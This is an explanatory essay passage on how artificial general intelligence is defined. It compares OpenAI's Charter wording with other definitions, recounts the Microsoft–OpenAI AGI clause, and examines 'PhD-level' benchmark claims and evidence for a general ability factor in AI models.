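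Because OpenAI's Charter uses the plural "systems", a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, could together satisfy its definition even if none of them was general. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as defining AGI in the singular, as "a highly autonomous system", which is closer to what most people mean. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* leaves work out of the definition and describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

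In the phrase "most economically valuable work", "most" could refer to tasks, occupations, workers or wages, and the Charter makes no exception for physical work. Google DeepMind's wording, which Fletcher and Vu Khan quote for comparison, covers only "most cognitive tasks". Including physical work makes a large difference. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI that did all those jobs and nothing else would still not do most work, whether measured by jobs or wages.

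### The same system under different readings

Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five occupations, each made up of ten tasks that take equal time. An AI does every task of programmers and lawyers better than a typical worker in those occupations. It is better than a typical nurse only at writing notes, checking prescriptions and planning shifts, and better than a typical builder only at estimating materials.

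| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Tasks the AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 20 | $150,000 | $3.0 million | 10 of 10 |
| Lawyer | 10 | $250,000 | $2.5 million | 10 of 10 |
| Office clerk | 20 | $50,000 | $1.0 million | 8 of 10 |
| Nurse | 25 | $80,000 | $2.0 million | 3 of 10 |
| Builder | 25 | $60,000 | $1.5 million | 1 of 10 |

Whether the AI outperforms humans at most of this economy's work depends on what we count.

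| What we count | The AI's share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 32 of 50 (64%) | Yes |
| Occupations the AI can do in full | 2 of 5 (40%) | No |
| Workers in those occupations | 30 of 100 (30%) | No |
| Pay in those occupations | $5.5 million of $10 million (55%) | Yes |
| Occupations the AI can do in full, desk jobs only | 2 of 3 (67%) | Yes |

The other parts of the definition can also change the result. If the AI beats typical lawyers but not the best ones, comparing it with the best lowers its share of pay from 55% to 30%. If it also needs a programmer to check its code, a strict reading of "highly autonomous" would exclude programming too, leaving no occupation it can do in full.

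"Economically valuable" suggests counting pay, which seems to make the wage bill the most natural measure. But AI affects wages. If employers stopped paying people to program and practice law, the remaining wage bill would be $4.5 million, and the AI couldn't do any of the remaining jobs in full. Its share would drop from 55% to zero even though it hadn't become any worse. Using wages from a fixed year before the AI arrived would prevent this, as long as everyone agreed on the year.

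### Close relatives of the Charter definition

The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar standard in 2005, called the employment test. Machines pass it by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and their progress is the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. The test has the advantage of giving a percentage instead of a yes or no, and the AI in the example would score at least 40%. Nilsson also wanted researchers to build systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each.

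Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, but the definition of that term has changed. In an early survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues used a much stricter definition in their later, larger surveys: unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The AI in the example fails this test because it can't do 18 of the 50 tasks. An AI that outperformed lawyers but cost more than they do would also fail, although the Charter doesn't mention cost.

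Grace and colleagues asked separately about the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The median date for full automation was 69 years later, even though one would expect the two questions to get similar answers, since occupations consist of tasks. If a change of wording could make that much difference, respondents probably did not have a settled view of when AI would match people at work.

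Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. We can't tell from the table whether the AI in the example qualifies, because that depends on what people do with it. A narrow system might qualify if it transformed energy or medicine, and a very general one might not if hardly anyone used it.

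Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also prefers "transformative AI" to AGI but gives it a more measurable meaning. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job and an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann counts AI as transformative once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The AI in the example could reach 55% and qualify if employers agreed it was worth hiring. Employers would also consider qualities that a list of tasks may miss, such as whether the agent asks for help at the right time.

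Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized a related idea in 2024, the drop-in remote worker. A company would take on this agent like a new employee, give it access to the usual software and messages, and leave it to complete projects lasting weeks. The definition excludes physical work, but it states a requirement that the Charter only implies, that an employer shouldn't have to reorganize the business around the AI.

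Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, finds "AGI" too imprecise and writes about "powerful AI" instead. As Wu summarizes Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, such a system matches or exceeds top experts in most important fields and can work alone on tasks that last hours, days or weeks. It can also run as millions of copies, each working much faster than a person. Amodei compares it with a Nobel Prize winner, a far higher standard than a typical worker. It needs no body, though it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. A system could therefore be powerful AI and still not meet the Charter definition if nursing and building count as work. The number of copies matters because one artificial expert would add little to an economy that already has many, while a million would add a new workforce.

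### What happened when the definition carried money

The Charter's vagueness did little harm while the definition was only part of a mission statement. It became a commercial problem when Microsoft's rights came to depend on whether OpenAI's board had declared AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the announcement of the 2019 deal, which covered the licensing of "pre-AGI technologies". The board, which had six members when VentureBeat reported on its role, was responsible for deciding a question in which OpenAI had a large financial interest.

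In 2023 the companies added a profit threshold of around $100 billion, which was at least measurable. The technology news site The Information reported on it the following year from documents it had obtained about the agreement. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit condition was added to the requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, so a system that met the Charter definition could still fall short. But the wording Willison reproduces required only that the systems have "the ability to generate" the profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn the money first, and the companies could have argued about a forecast instead.

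Profit is easier to count than intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Google's parent, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody thinks its advertising software is AGI. A general system might also earn little if competitors sold equally good ones. Fletcher and Vu Khan also ask what it would mean for AGI to "generate" the profit. They argue that if ordinary product income counts, the threshold is in effect a time limit of perhaps ten years on Microsoft's access.

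The arrangement led to disputes. In June 2025, Microsoft wanted the AGI provision removed and OpenAI was refusing, according to Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). Fortune adds that Microsoft reportedly feared OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, had claimed in a lawsuit that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. Few people without a legal reason would have described GPT-4 that way, but if a court had agreed with Musk, Microsoft's right to use the model would have been in doubt.

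When OpenAI (2025) announced the expert panel in October 2025, it also announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. This made a declaration of AGI much less dangerous for Microsoft, but OpenAI still had a reason to want it early and Microsoft had a reason to want it late. The panel's verification would end OpenAI's obligation to share revenue, and it would also end Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods if they hadn't already expired in 2030.

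A panel can correct for bias, but it needs a rule to apply. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies didn't disclose the panel's members or its criteria. On a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear that they had no shared definition. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were still unchanged, but they didn't publish the definition.

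Two months later, on April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Decoder reports the same. OpenAI's mission didn't change. The day before the announcement, Altman (2026) had repeated in *Our principles* that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, without defining AGI.

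Two companies with good lawyers and close knowledge of the models had seven years to turn AGI into a workable contract term, and they settled on calendar dates instead. This is fairly strong evidence that the Charter definition can't resolve a dispute between parties with opposing interests. It may still be good enough for a mission statement, which doesn't have to set out the parties' obligations to each other.

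### Whether to keep the term

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further. They argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AGI should not be treated as an important event, because no threshold of ability will bring sudden economic effects. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which observers recognized at once and which immediately changed what a government could do. AI affects the economy more slowly, because companies have to build products around it and reorganize their work, and regulators have to adapt. They expect these changes to take decades.

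They argue that this creates a dilemma. If we define AGI by what a system can do, businesses and governments can't tell from an announcement of its arrival what they should do. If we define it by its effects, we won't know it has arrived until long afterwards. Karnofsky's transformative AI has the second problem. The Charter definition has the first, since an employer who accepted that AI outperformed humans at most economically valuable work would still have to find out whether it could do the jobs in their own business.

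The argument is less convincing for abilities that people can use without reorganizing anything, such as hacking. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Business Standard reports that, in testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine of Google's browser. OpenAI responded by limiting the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. Crossing a threshold of ability can therefore call for immediate action, but this threshold concerns a single skill and OpenAI had described it beforehand, which is rather different from announcing AGI. The example suggests that AI does have milestones, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI isn't a useful one.

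*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) criticizes the term's effect on researchers. It argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who say they are working toward AGI may want quite different things. It also argues that a vague goal encourages bad science, because nobody can say what result would count as failure. The paper warns of "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. It recommends that researchers choose more specific goals, pursue a variety of them, and involve more people in choosing.

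Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answers the complaint about vagueness by pointing out that a vague destination can still give a clear direction to someone far away. A driver leaving Madrid for Paris knows which road to take without having chosen a street in Paris. Similarly, when the best AI systems could only play chess or filter spam, researchers needed to make them more general under almost any definition of AGI.

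Irving's reply works best for the period when Goertzel and Legg were looking for a name. The definitions now call for different work, so developers need a more exact goal, just as the driver needs an address on reaching the outskirts of Paris. A developer who wanted to satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues would work on long-term memory. Satisfying the Charter would require robots if physical work is included, while a developer aiming at Amodei's powerful AI could ignore robots and try to build a system that surpasses the best scientists. "AGI" can still describe the field's general ambition, but developers can no longer use the term alone to decide what to work on next.

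A 2026 proposal would keep the term but require people to settle its definition before judging whether a system meets it. They would first rate how suitable the definition is for deciding a claim, then ask who wrote it, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check, and who can change it. The 2019 arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft does badly on these questions because OpenAI wrote the definition, stood to benefit and did the certifying. The 2025 panel improved outside checking, but the criteria remained secret.

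The proposal was tried on the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on performance, and left it undecided under definitions based on economic work. That evidence is too old to settle the question for Astra, and independent raters still need to test the proposal. But the basic procedure is sensible and would be easy enough to apply to the Charter. Before testing the model, OpenAI would have to publish the list of jobs, the year whose wages set the weights, the workers used for comparison and the amount of human help allowed.

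## What "PhD-level" claims rest on

AI companies were calling their models "PhD-level" well before Brockman and Huang said AGI had arrived. The phrase sounds more exact than "AGI" because most people know roughly what a doctorate is, and the companies had exam scores to support it.

### How the claim grew

OpenAI made a careful version of the claim in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry. OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the hardest part, GPQA Diamond. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe*, while o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt at each question.

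That lead came largely from physics, where o1 scored 92.8%. It scored 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, both below the experts' overall average. OpenAI added that the results meant only that o1 was better at solving some problems that a person with a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

Later claims were much broader. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that Grok 4, from his company xAI, was better than PhD level on academic questions in every subject, though he admitted that it might lack common sense and hadn't discovered any new physics. "Every subject" was an overstatement even for academic questions, because by xAI's own figures the strongest version of Grok 4 scored about 44% on Humanity's Last Exam, where specialists score around 90% in their own fields.

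A month later Sam Altman called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, in any area you need" (quoted by Tangermann in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*). OpenAI's scores had improved by then, and the strongest version of GPT-5 reached 88.4% on GPQA Diamond. But in eleven months OpenAI's claim had expanded from some problems in three sciences to every subject, a range no exam covers.

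### Hassabis's reply

In an interview at the All-In Summit in September 2025, Demis Hassabis said that competitors often described current systems as "PhD intelligences", and added, "I think that's nonsense" (transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"* reports that he accepted that the systems had some PhD-level capabilities. But he said that they were not generally capable, and that a general intelligence ought to perform at that level across the board.

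One of his reasons was that chatbots were inconsistent. Depending on how a question was phrased, they could make simple mistakes in high school math or even in counting, which he thought should be impossible for a true AGI. Another was that they lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. He also said that they couldn't notice a pattern in one subject and apply it in another, as great scientists do. He thought AGI was five to ten years away, a forecast he has since shortened.

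Hassabis runs a competitor to OpenAI, and Tangermann points out that Google's Gemini 2.5 had similar faults. Tangermann's headline accuses OpenAI of lying, which goes further than anything Hassabis said. Hassabis's complaint is more useful as a list of faults to check again in late 2026.

High school math is no longer a good example, since the leading models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Counting still is, at least in pictures, and the evidence comes from Hassabis's own company. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But the questions come in groups of four similar ones, and on average those five models answered every question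 in a group correctly, every time, for only 85.8% of the groups. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects alone caused 23%.

These figures probably overstate how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) also reports significant progress on such tasks within six months. Still, even the best systems do not meet Hassabis's "across the board" standard. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1% on an October test of understanding everyday scenes, which included judging whether a car would fit through a gap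 between parked cars.

Continual learning is harder to judge. In January 2026, Hassabis still listed it as a gap, along with long-term memory, planning and learning from a few examples (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a partial substitute in the company's coding tool, Codex. During a long job, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work when there is too much to read at once. This helps it remember what it has tried, but doesn't change the underlying model. A doctoral student who spent as long on a problem would usually get better at solving similar ones.

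### What a GPQA question requires

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". The reference site LabIndex explains that GPQA's designers wanted it for research on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. This research required questions with definite answers that an intelligent outsider couldn't find by searching the web. GPQA was later used to rank models against people with doctorates.

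Specialists wrote 448 four-choice questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried them, as did skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts, who had PhDs or were working toward them, scored 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes identified in retrospect, and that the outsiders scored 34%.

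Guessing alone would give 25%, so the outsiders' score is worse than it looks. If someone knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, their expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this formula, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. The formula is crude, because people can often rule out one or two options, but it shows how little the web helped.

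GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Selecting questions this way inflates the original experts' scores, so OpenAI was right to recruit new experts for its comparison with o1. The new experts missed about 30% of the questions. "PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA is therefore apparently not very high, perhaps because a physicist who works on lasers may have forgotten most of what they once knew about stars.

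An invented question in the same style, though easier than most of the real ones, shows what answering correctly requires. A healthy woman has healthy parents and a brother with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that develops only in people with two faulty copies of a gene. Her healthy partner comes from a population where 1 person in 25 is a carrier, meaning they have one faulty copy. She tests negative on a test that detects 90% of carriers and never gives a false positive. What is the chance that the couple's first child will have the disease? The options are 1 in 150, 1 in 600, 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 1,500.

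Since the brother has two faulty copies, both parents must be carriers. On average, out of every four children of such parents, one has no faulty copy, two have one and one has two. The woman is healthy, which rules out the last case and leaves a 2/3 chance that she is a carrier. The negative test makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the test misses a tenth of carriers. Her chance of being a carrier is now

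$$\frac{\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{10}}{\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{3}} = \frac{1}{6}$$

If both partners are carriers, the child has a 1/4 chance of inheriting two faulty copies. The answer is therefore 1/6 × 1/25 × 1/4, or 1 in 600.

Each of the other options comes from a plausible mistake. Ignoring the negative test gives 1 in 150, starting from a carrier chance of 1/2 instead of 2/3 gives 1 in 1,100, and multiplying 2/3 by 1/10 without dividing by the total gives 1 in 1,500. A test-taker could look up each of the necessary facts but would still have to know which ones matter and how to combine them. That is expertise, and a model that does this reliably on much harder questions has it too.

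The question also leaves out much of an expert's job. It includes all the necessary information, exactly one option is correct, and the person who wrote it already knows which. A genetic counselor would have to check the brother's diagnosis, find out which mutations the test covered, and then explain a risk of 1 in 600 to two worried people.

GPT-4 got 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. OpenAI reports 96.0% for Astra and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to LabIndex, the research group Epoch AI put the highest meaningful score at about 95%, because roughly 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid. Astra missed about 8 of the 198 questions. If at least 10 are invalid, it must have given the official answer to a couple of faulty questions, either by luck or because it had seen them in training. The benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models.

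The comparison with PhDs also understates the models' breadth. Astra does well in all three sciences, while OpenAI's experts each had a doctorate in one field. A chemist who tried the physics questions would be one of the outsiders, who score 34%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be broader and harder than earlier exams, which the best models were close to mastering. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, which makes guessing much less useful than on GPQA. Some questions require long mathematical reasoning, while others depend on very obscure knowledge, such as how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

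The organizers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and the organizers accepted it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve them, and the organizers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

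OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% in early 2025. By February 2026 the record was 48.4%, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Astra scored 57.2% in September with tools such as web search, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, also with tools. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields.

Part of this rise comes from how the organizers built the exam. They had removed almost every question that the models of 2024 could answer, so those models were bound to score near zero. Also, o1 didn't have the tools that Fable 5.2 had. But neither point comes close to explaining a rise of 66 percentage points. The organizers also worked to remove questions that a search could answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) describes how they looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, then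 checked each one by hand.

The filter tended to keep questions whose official answers were wrong. If a model answered such a question correctly, the organizers would record a failure and keep the question. In 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. This hardly mattered when the best score was 8%, but at 74%, bad questions may make up a large part of those the best model still misses. A smaller, cleaner set is therefore useful, and the organizers have since issued one called HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis.

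Phan and colleagues stated in advance that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI. They also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer, and the models of early 2025 often reported high confidence in wrong ones. Knowing when a question is beyond you is part of being an expert, and a percentage of correct answers doesn't measure it.

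### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is the closest of the three to research. Mathematicians wrote original problems and kept most of them unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Each has a definite answer, often a very large number, that a program can check and nobody is likely to guess. Tier 4 is the hardest level.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the current version of Tier 4. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. The percentages suggest a set of about 41 problems, in which case Astra missed one. OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to a large fraction of its problems, but this is less worrying because Anthropic's models also did well.

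Most people with a PhD in mathematics would do badly on Tier 4, because its problems come from many specialties and each is hard even for specialists in that area. "PhD-level" is therefore too modest a description of Astra's performance on it. But someone else wrote the problems and made sure each had an answer a program could check. Research mathematicians have to find a problem worth solving, often without knowing whether it has a solution.

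### What a doctorate certifies

Universities award PhDs for original research, not for exam results. Doctoral students choose a question that nobody has answered, usually with a supervisor's help, and spend several years working on it. They then defend the result to examiners, who can challenge any part of it. Many universities also set exams, but students normally take them before doing most of the research.

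The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow based a definition on that earlier stage in Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025). He suggested that PhD-level intelligence is the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. In his view, knowing facts isn't enough, because anyone can look them up. Many doctoral programs test this understanding with an oral exam on a list of papers.

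Fortnow gave GPT-5 a similar exam on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest routes through a network. One paper proves that the algorithm is optimal for a task that includes sorting places by distance. The other proves that it isn't optimal when sorting isn't required. A student has to understand both papers to see why the results are compatible. Fortnow found GPT-5's answers more technical than he would have liked, but thought it would probably have passed. By his definition, Altman's claim was plausible in at least one field.

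He didn't think this made GPT-5 equivalent to a person with a PhD, because a doctorate also requires significant original research. One of his readers proposed a stricter definition of a PhD-level system as one that a supervisor could direct to write a thesis. Given an existing result, it would generate the questions a bright student might ask and produce a paper that extends the result to a new case.

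In an extract on the data visualization site FlowingData, Claus Wilke argues that a PhD takes tenacity but not exceptional intelligence, and that AI presumably has the tenacity as long as someone pays for it. He thinks AI lacks the ability to reason, to reflect on its own thinking, and to build an accurate mental model of a topic and update it over time. Above all, he thinks researchers need to cope with situations that few people have met or written about.

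A system could satisfy Fortnow's definition but not Wilke's, because understanding a paper means following an argument someone else has already found. Wilke's doubt about whether AI can "actually reason" is hard to maintain now that models have proved open conjectures. His point about updating a mental model is stronger. The questions on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are independent, so a model doesn't have to change its approach to one because of what it learned from another. In a research project, a failed experiment in the second year may change the question, the method and what counts as a good result.

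Fortnow's definition better fits what companies have measured, though he also tested whether a model can discuss research when someone questions it, which the exams leave out. The exam scores support only the narrower claim that the best models of late 2026 can usually answer a self-contained question written by specialists who already know its one answer and can check it. On GPQA Diamond, these models do so more often than people with PhDs in the relevant science, and they solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, they still score lower than specialists do in their own subjects, but probably much higher than any one person could across the whole exam.

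## Whether expert scores imply general ability

Few people who treat a high exam score as a sign of AGI write out their reasoning. It seems to go like this:

1. The system scores at or above the level of human experts on a hard test.
2. People who score that well have broad ability.
3. What holds for people in this respect also holds for the system.
4. So the system has broad ability at the human level, which makes it AGI.

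In this argument, AGI has to mean something like matching the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, because a definition based on paid work would need at least one more premise. Under the first definition, the conclusion more or less follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the argument has to say which premise is wrong.

### What the score is evidence of

The usual worry about the first premise is contamination, where a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training text and the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. Faulty questions provide a rough check, as they do on GPQA, because a model that had memorized the official answers would match them even on those questions. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that about 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, an older general-knowledge exam, contain errors. Leading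 models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so they evidently haven't memorized all the official answers. But a model that had memorized a third of the exam could easily pass this check.

Keeping questions secret is a better safeguard against contamination. Most FrontierMath problems, for example, are unpublished, so contamination can't be the main reason for the high scores on it.

Developers can also train a model towards a test without seeing it, by giving the model thousands of similar problems. This is legitimate, but it raises Chollet's objection that skill gained through practice may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Suppose two students get the same mark in French, one after living in Lyon for a year and the other after practising past papers for a year. Only the first is likely to cope with an unexpected conversation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that AI companies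 optimize their models against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that psychologists don't face when they test people's intelligence.

Both worries are about construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to the review, a model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity as a measure of intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. Weak links between tasks and abilities can also lead to poorly supported scientific claims and bad policy, according to the review, which includes a checklist to help benchmark designers avoid such weak links.

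A test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. GPQA is probably a good test of whether a model can answer closed science questions, a fair test of whether it understands science, and a poor test of whether it could run a laboratory. Astra's high score is therefore much better evidence that it can answer such questions than that it could run a laboratory. Most AI benchmarks have a similar limit, because their tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Timothy B. Lee notes that tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, and that it isn't always clear what needs doing.

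So the first premise is true only of certain kinds of closed, checkable problems. The other premises have to justify generalizing from those problems to everything else.

### Why people's scores go together

With people, it is often reasonable to infer general ability from expert scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and later researchers have found the same pattern across many populations and sets of tests. They call the common factor g, for general intelligence, and it usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. It also helps predict people's education, job performance and health, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. If all you know about someone is that they got top marks in physics, you can sensibly guess that they would learn accounting faster than most people.

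A simplified case shows what these percentages mean. Suppose that there are K tests and that every pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. One factor can then explain this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Five unrelated tests give 20%, and five tests with a correlation of 0.4 give 52%, about what psychologists find in people.

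Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with processing speed or a particular brain network. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests would correlate without any single cause if each drew on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. A more recent theory holds that abilities help each other develop, as when reading builds the vocabulary a child needs for reasoning. On the last two accounts, g is a useful summary of a person's abilities but doesn't produce them.

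Whether the third premise holds depends on which account is right. If g is a single power that any intelligent thing might have, a system with high scores may well have it. If people's abilities are correlated because of how children develop, we have little reason to expect the same correlation in software, which is made in a completely different way.

Another, simpler reason the second premise works for people is that anyone who can sit a physics exam can almost certainly count mugs, follow a conversation and judge whether a car will fit through a gap. Examiners don't test these abilities because nearly everyone has them, but an AI might not. Astra beats specialists with PhDs on GPQA but did far worse than ordinary people on October's test of everyday scenes. Astra can't be both well above experts and well below ordinary people on a single scale of ability, so these results are fairly direct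 evidence against the third premise.

### Whether AI scores go together

AI models that score higher than others on one benchmark also tend to score higher on other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, and that number predicts the model's scores on the individual benchmarks well. Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79 when they were in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 when they were in different categories.

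Factor analyses find the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor explained about 66% of the variation across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, though its data support up to three factors. All three figures are higher than the usual human one, which, taken at face value, suggests that AI has a stronger general factor than people do.

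These studies call for caution partly because they mix old models with new ones. If you tested children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly, because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost anything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* corrects for this. On five benchmarks and 19 models, one factor explained 90% of the variation. With the trend over time subtracted, so that each model was in effect compared with others of its own date, the average correlation was 0.71 and the factor still explained 77%. The sample is small, but release dates evidently don't account for most of the pattern.

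Another possibility is that companies improve many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two worlds that would produce nearly the same data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. An expert score in one subject would be good evidence of ability in a subject the model wasn't trained for only in the deep world.

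The evidence for deciding between the two worlds is weak. Epoch AI found that one component explained about half the variation in its data, and that a second, barely significant one distinguished models that were good at working as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. It called the second component "Claudiness" because those models were mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently hadn't spread to advanced mathematics, as we would expect in the contingent world. Claude's weakness in mathematics has since disappeared, but that fits both worlds, since Anthropic could have removed it either by training Claude on mathematics or by making it more capable in general.

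The benchmarks may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* makes the related criticism that factor analysis is informative only if the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one. The blog also notes that a 2023 study found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), whereas Ilić and Gignac found one.

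Even a perfect common factor wouldn't show that a model with expert scores has general ability. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 on running a restaurant. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variation, but the best model is still terrible at running a restaurant. Factor analysis can show whether a model that is better than its rivals at one task is also better than them at others. To judge whether the model is AGI, we need to compare it with people on each task, which correlations between models don't do.

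### Jagged ability

Researchers use the word "jaggedness" to describe expert performance on some tasks alongside failure on others that people find no harder. A mild form appears even within the work that AI companies care about most. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

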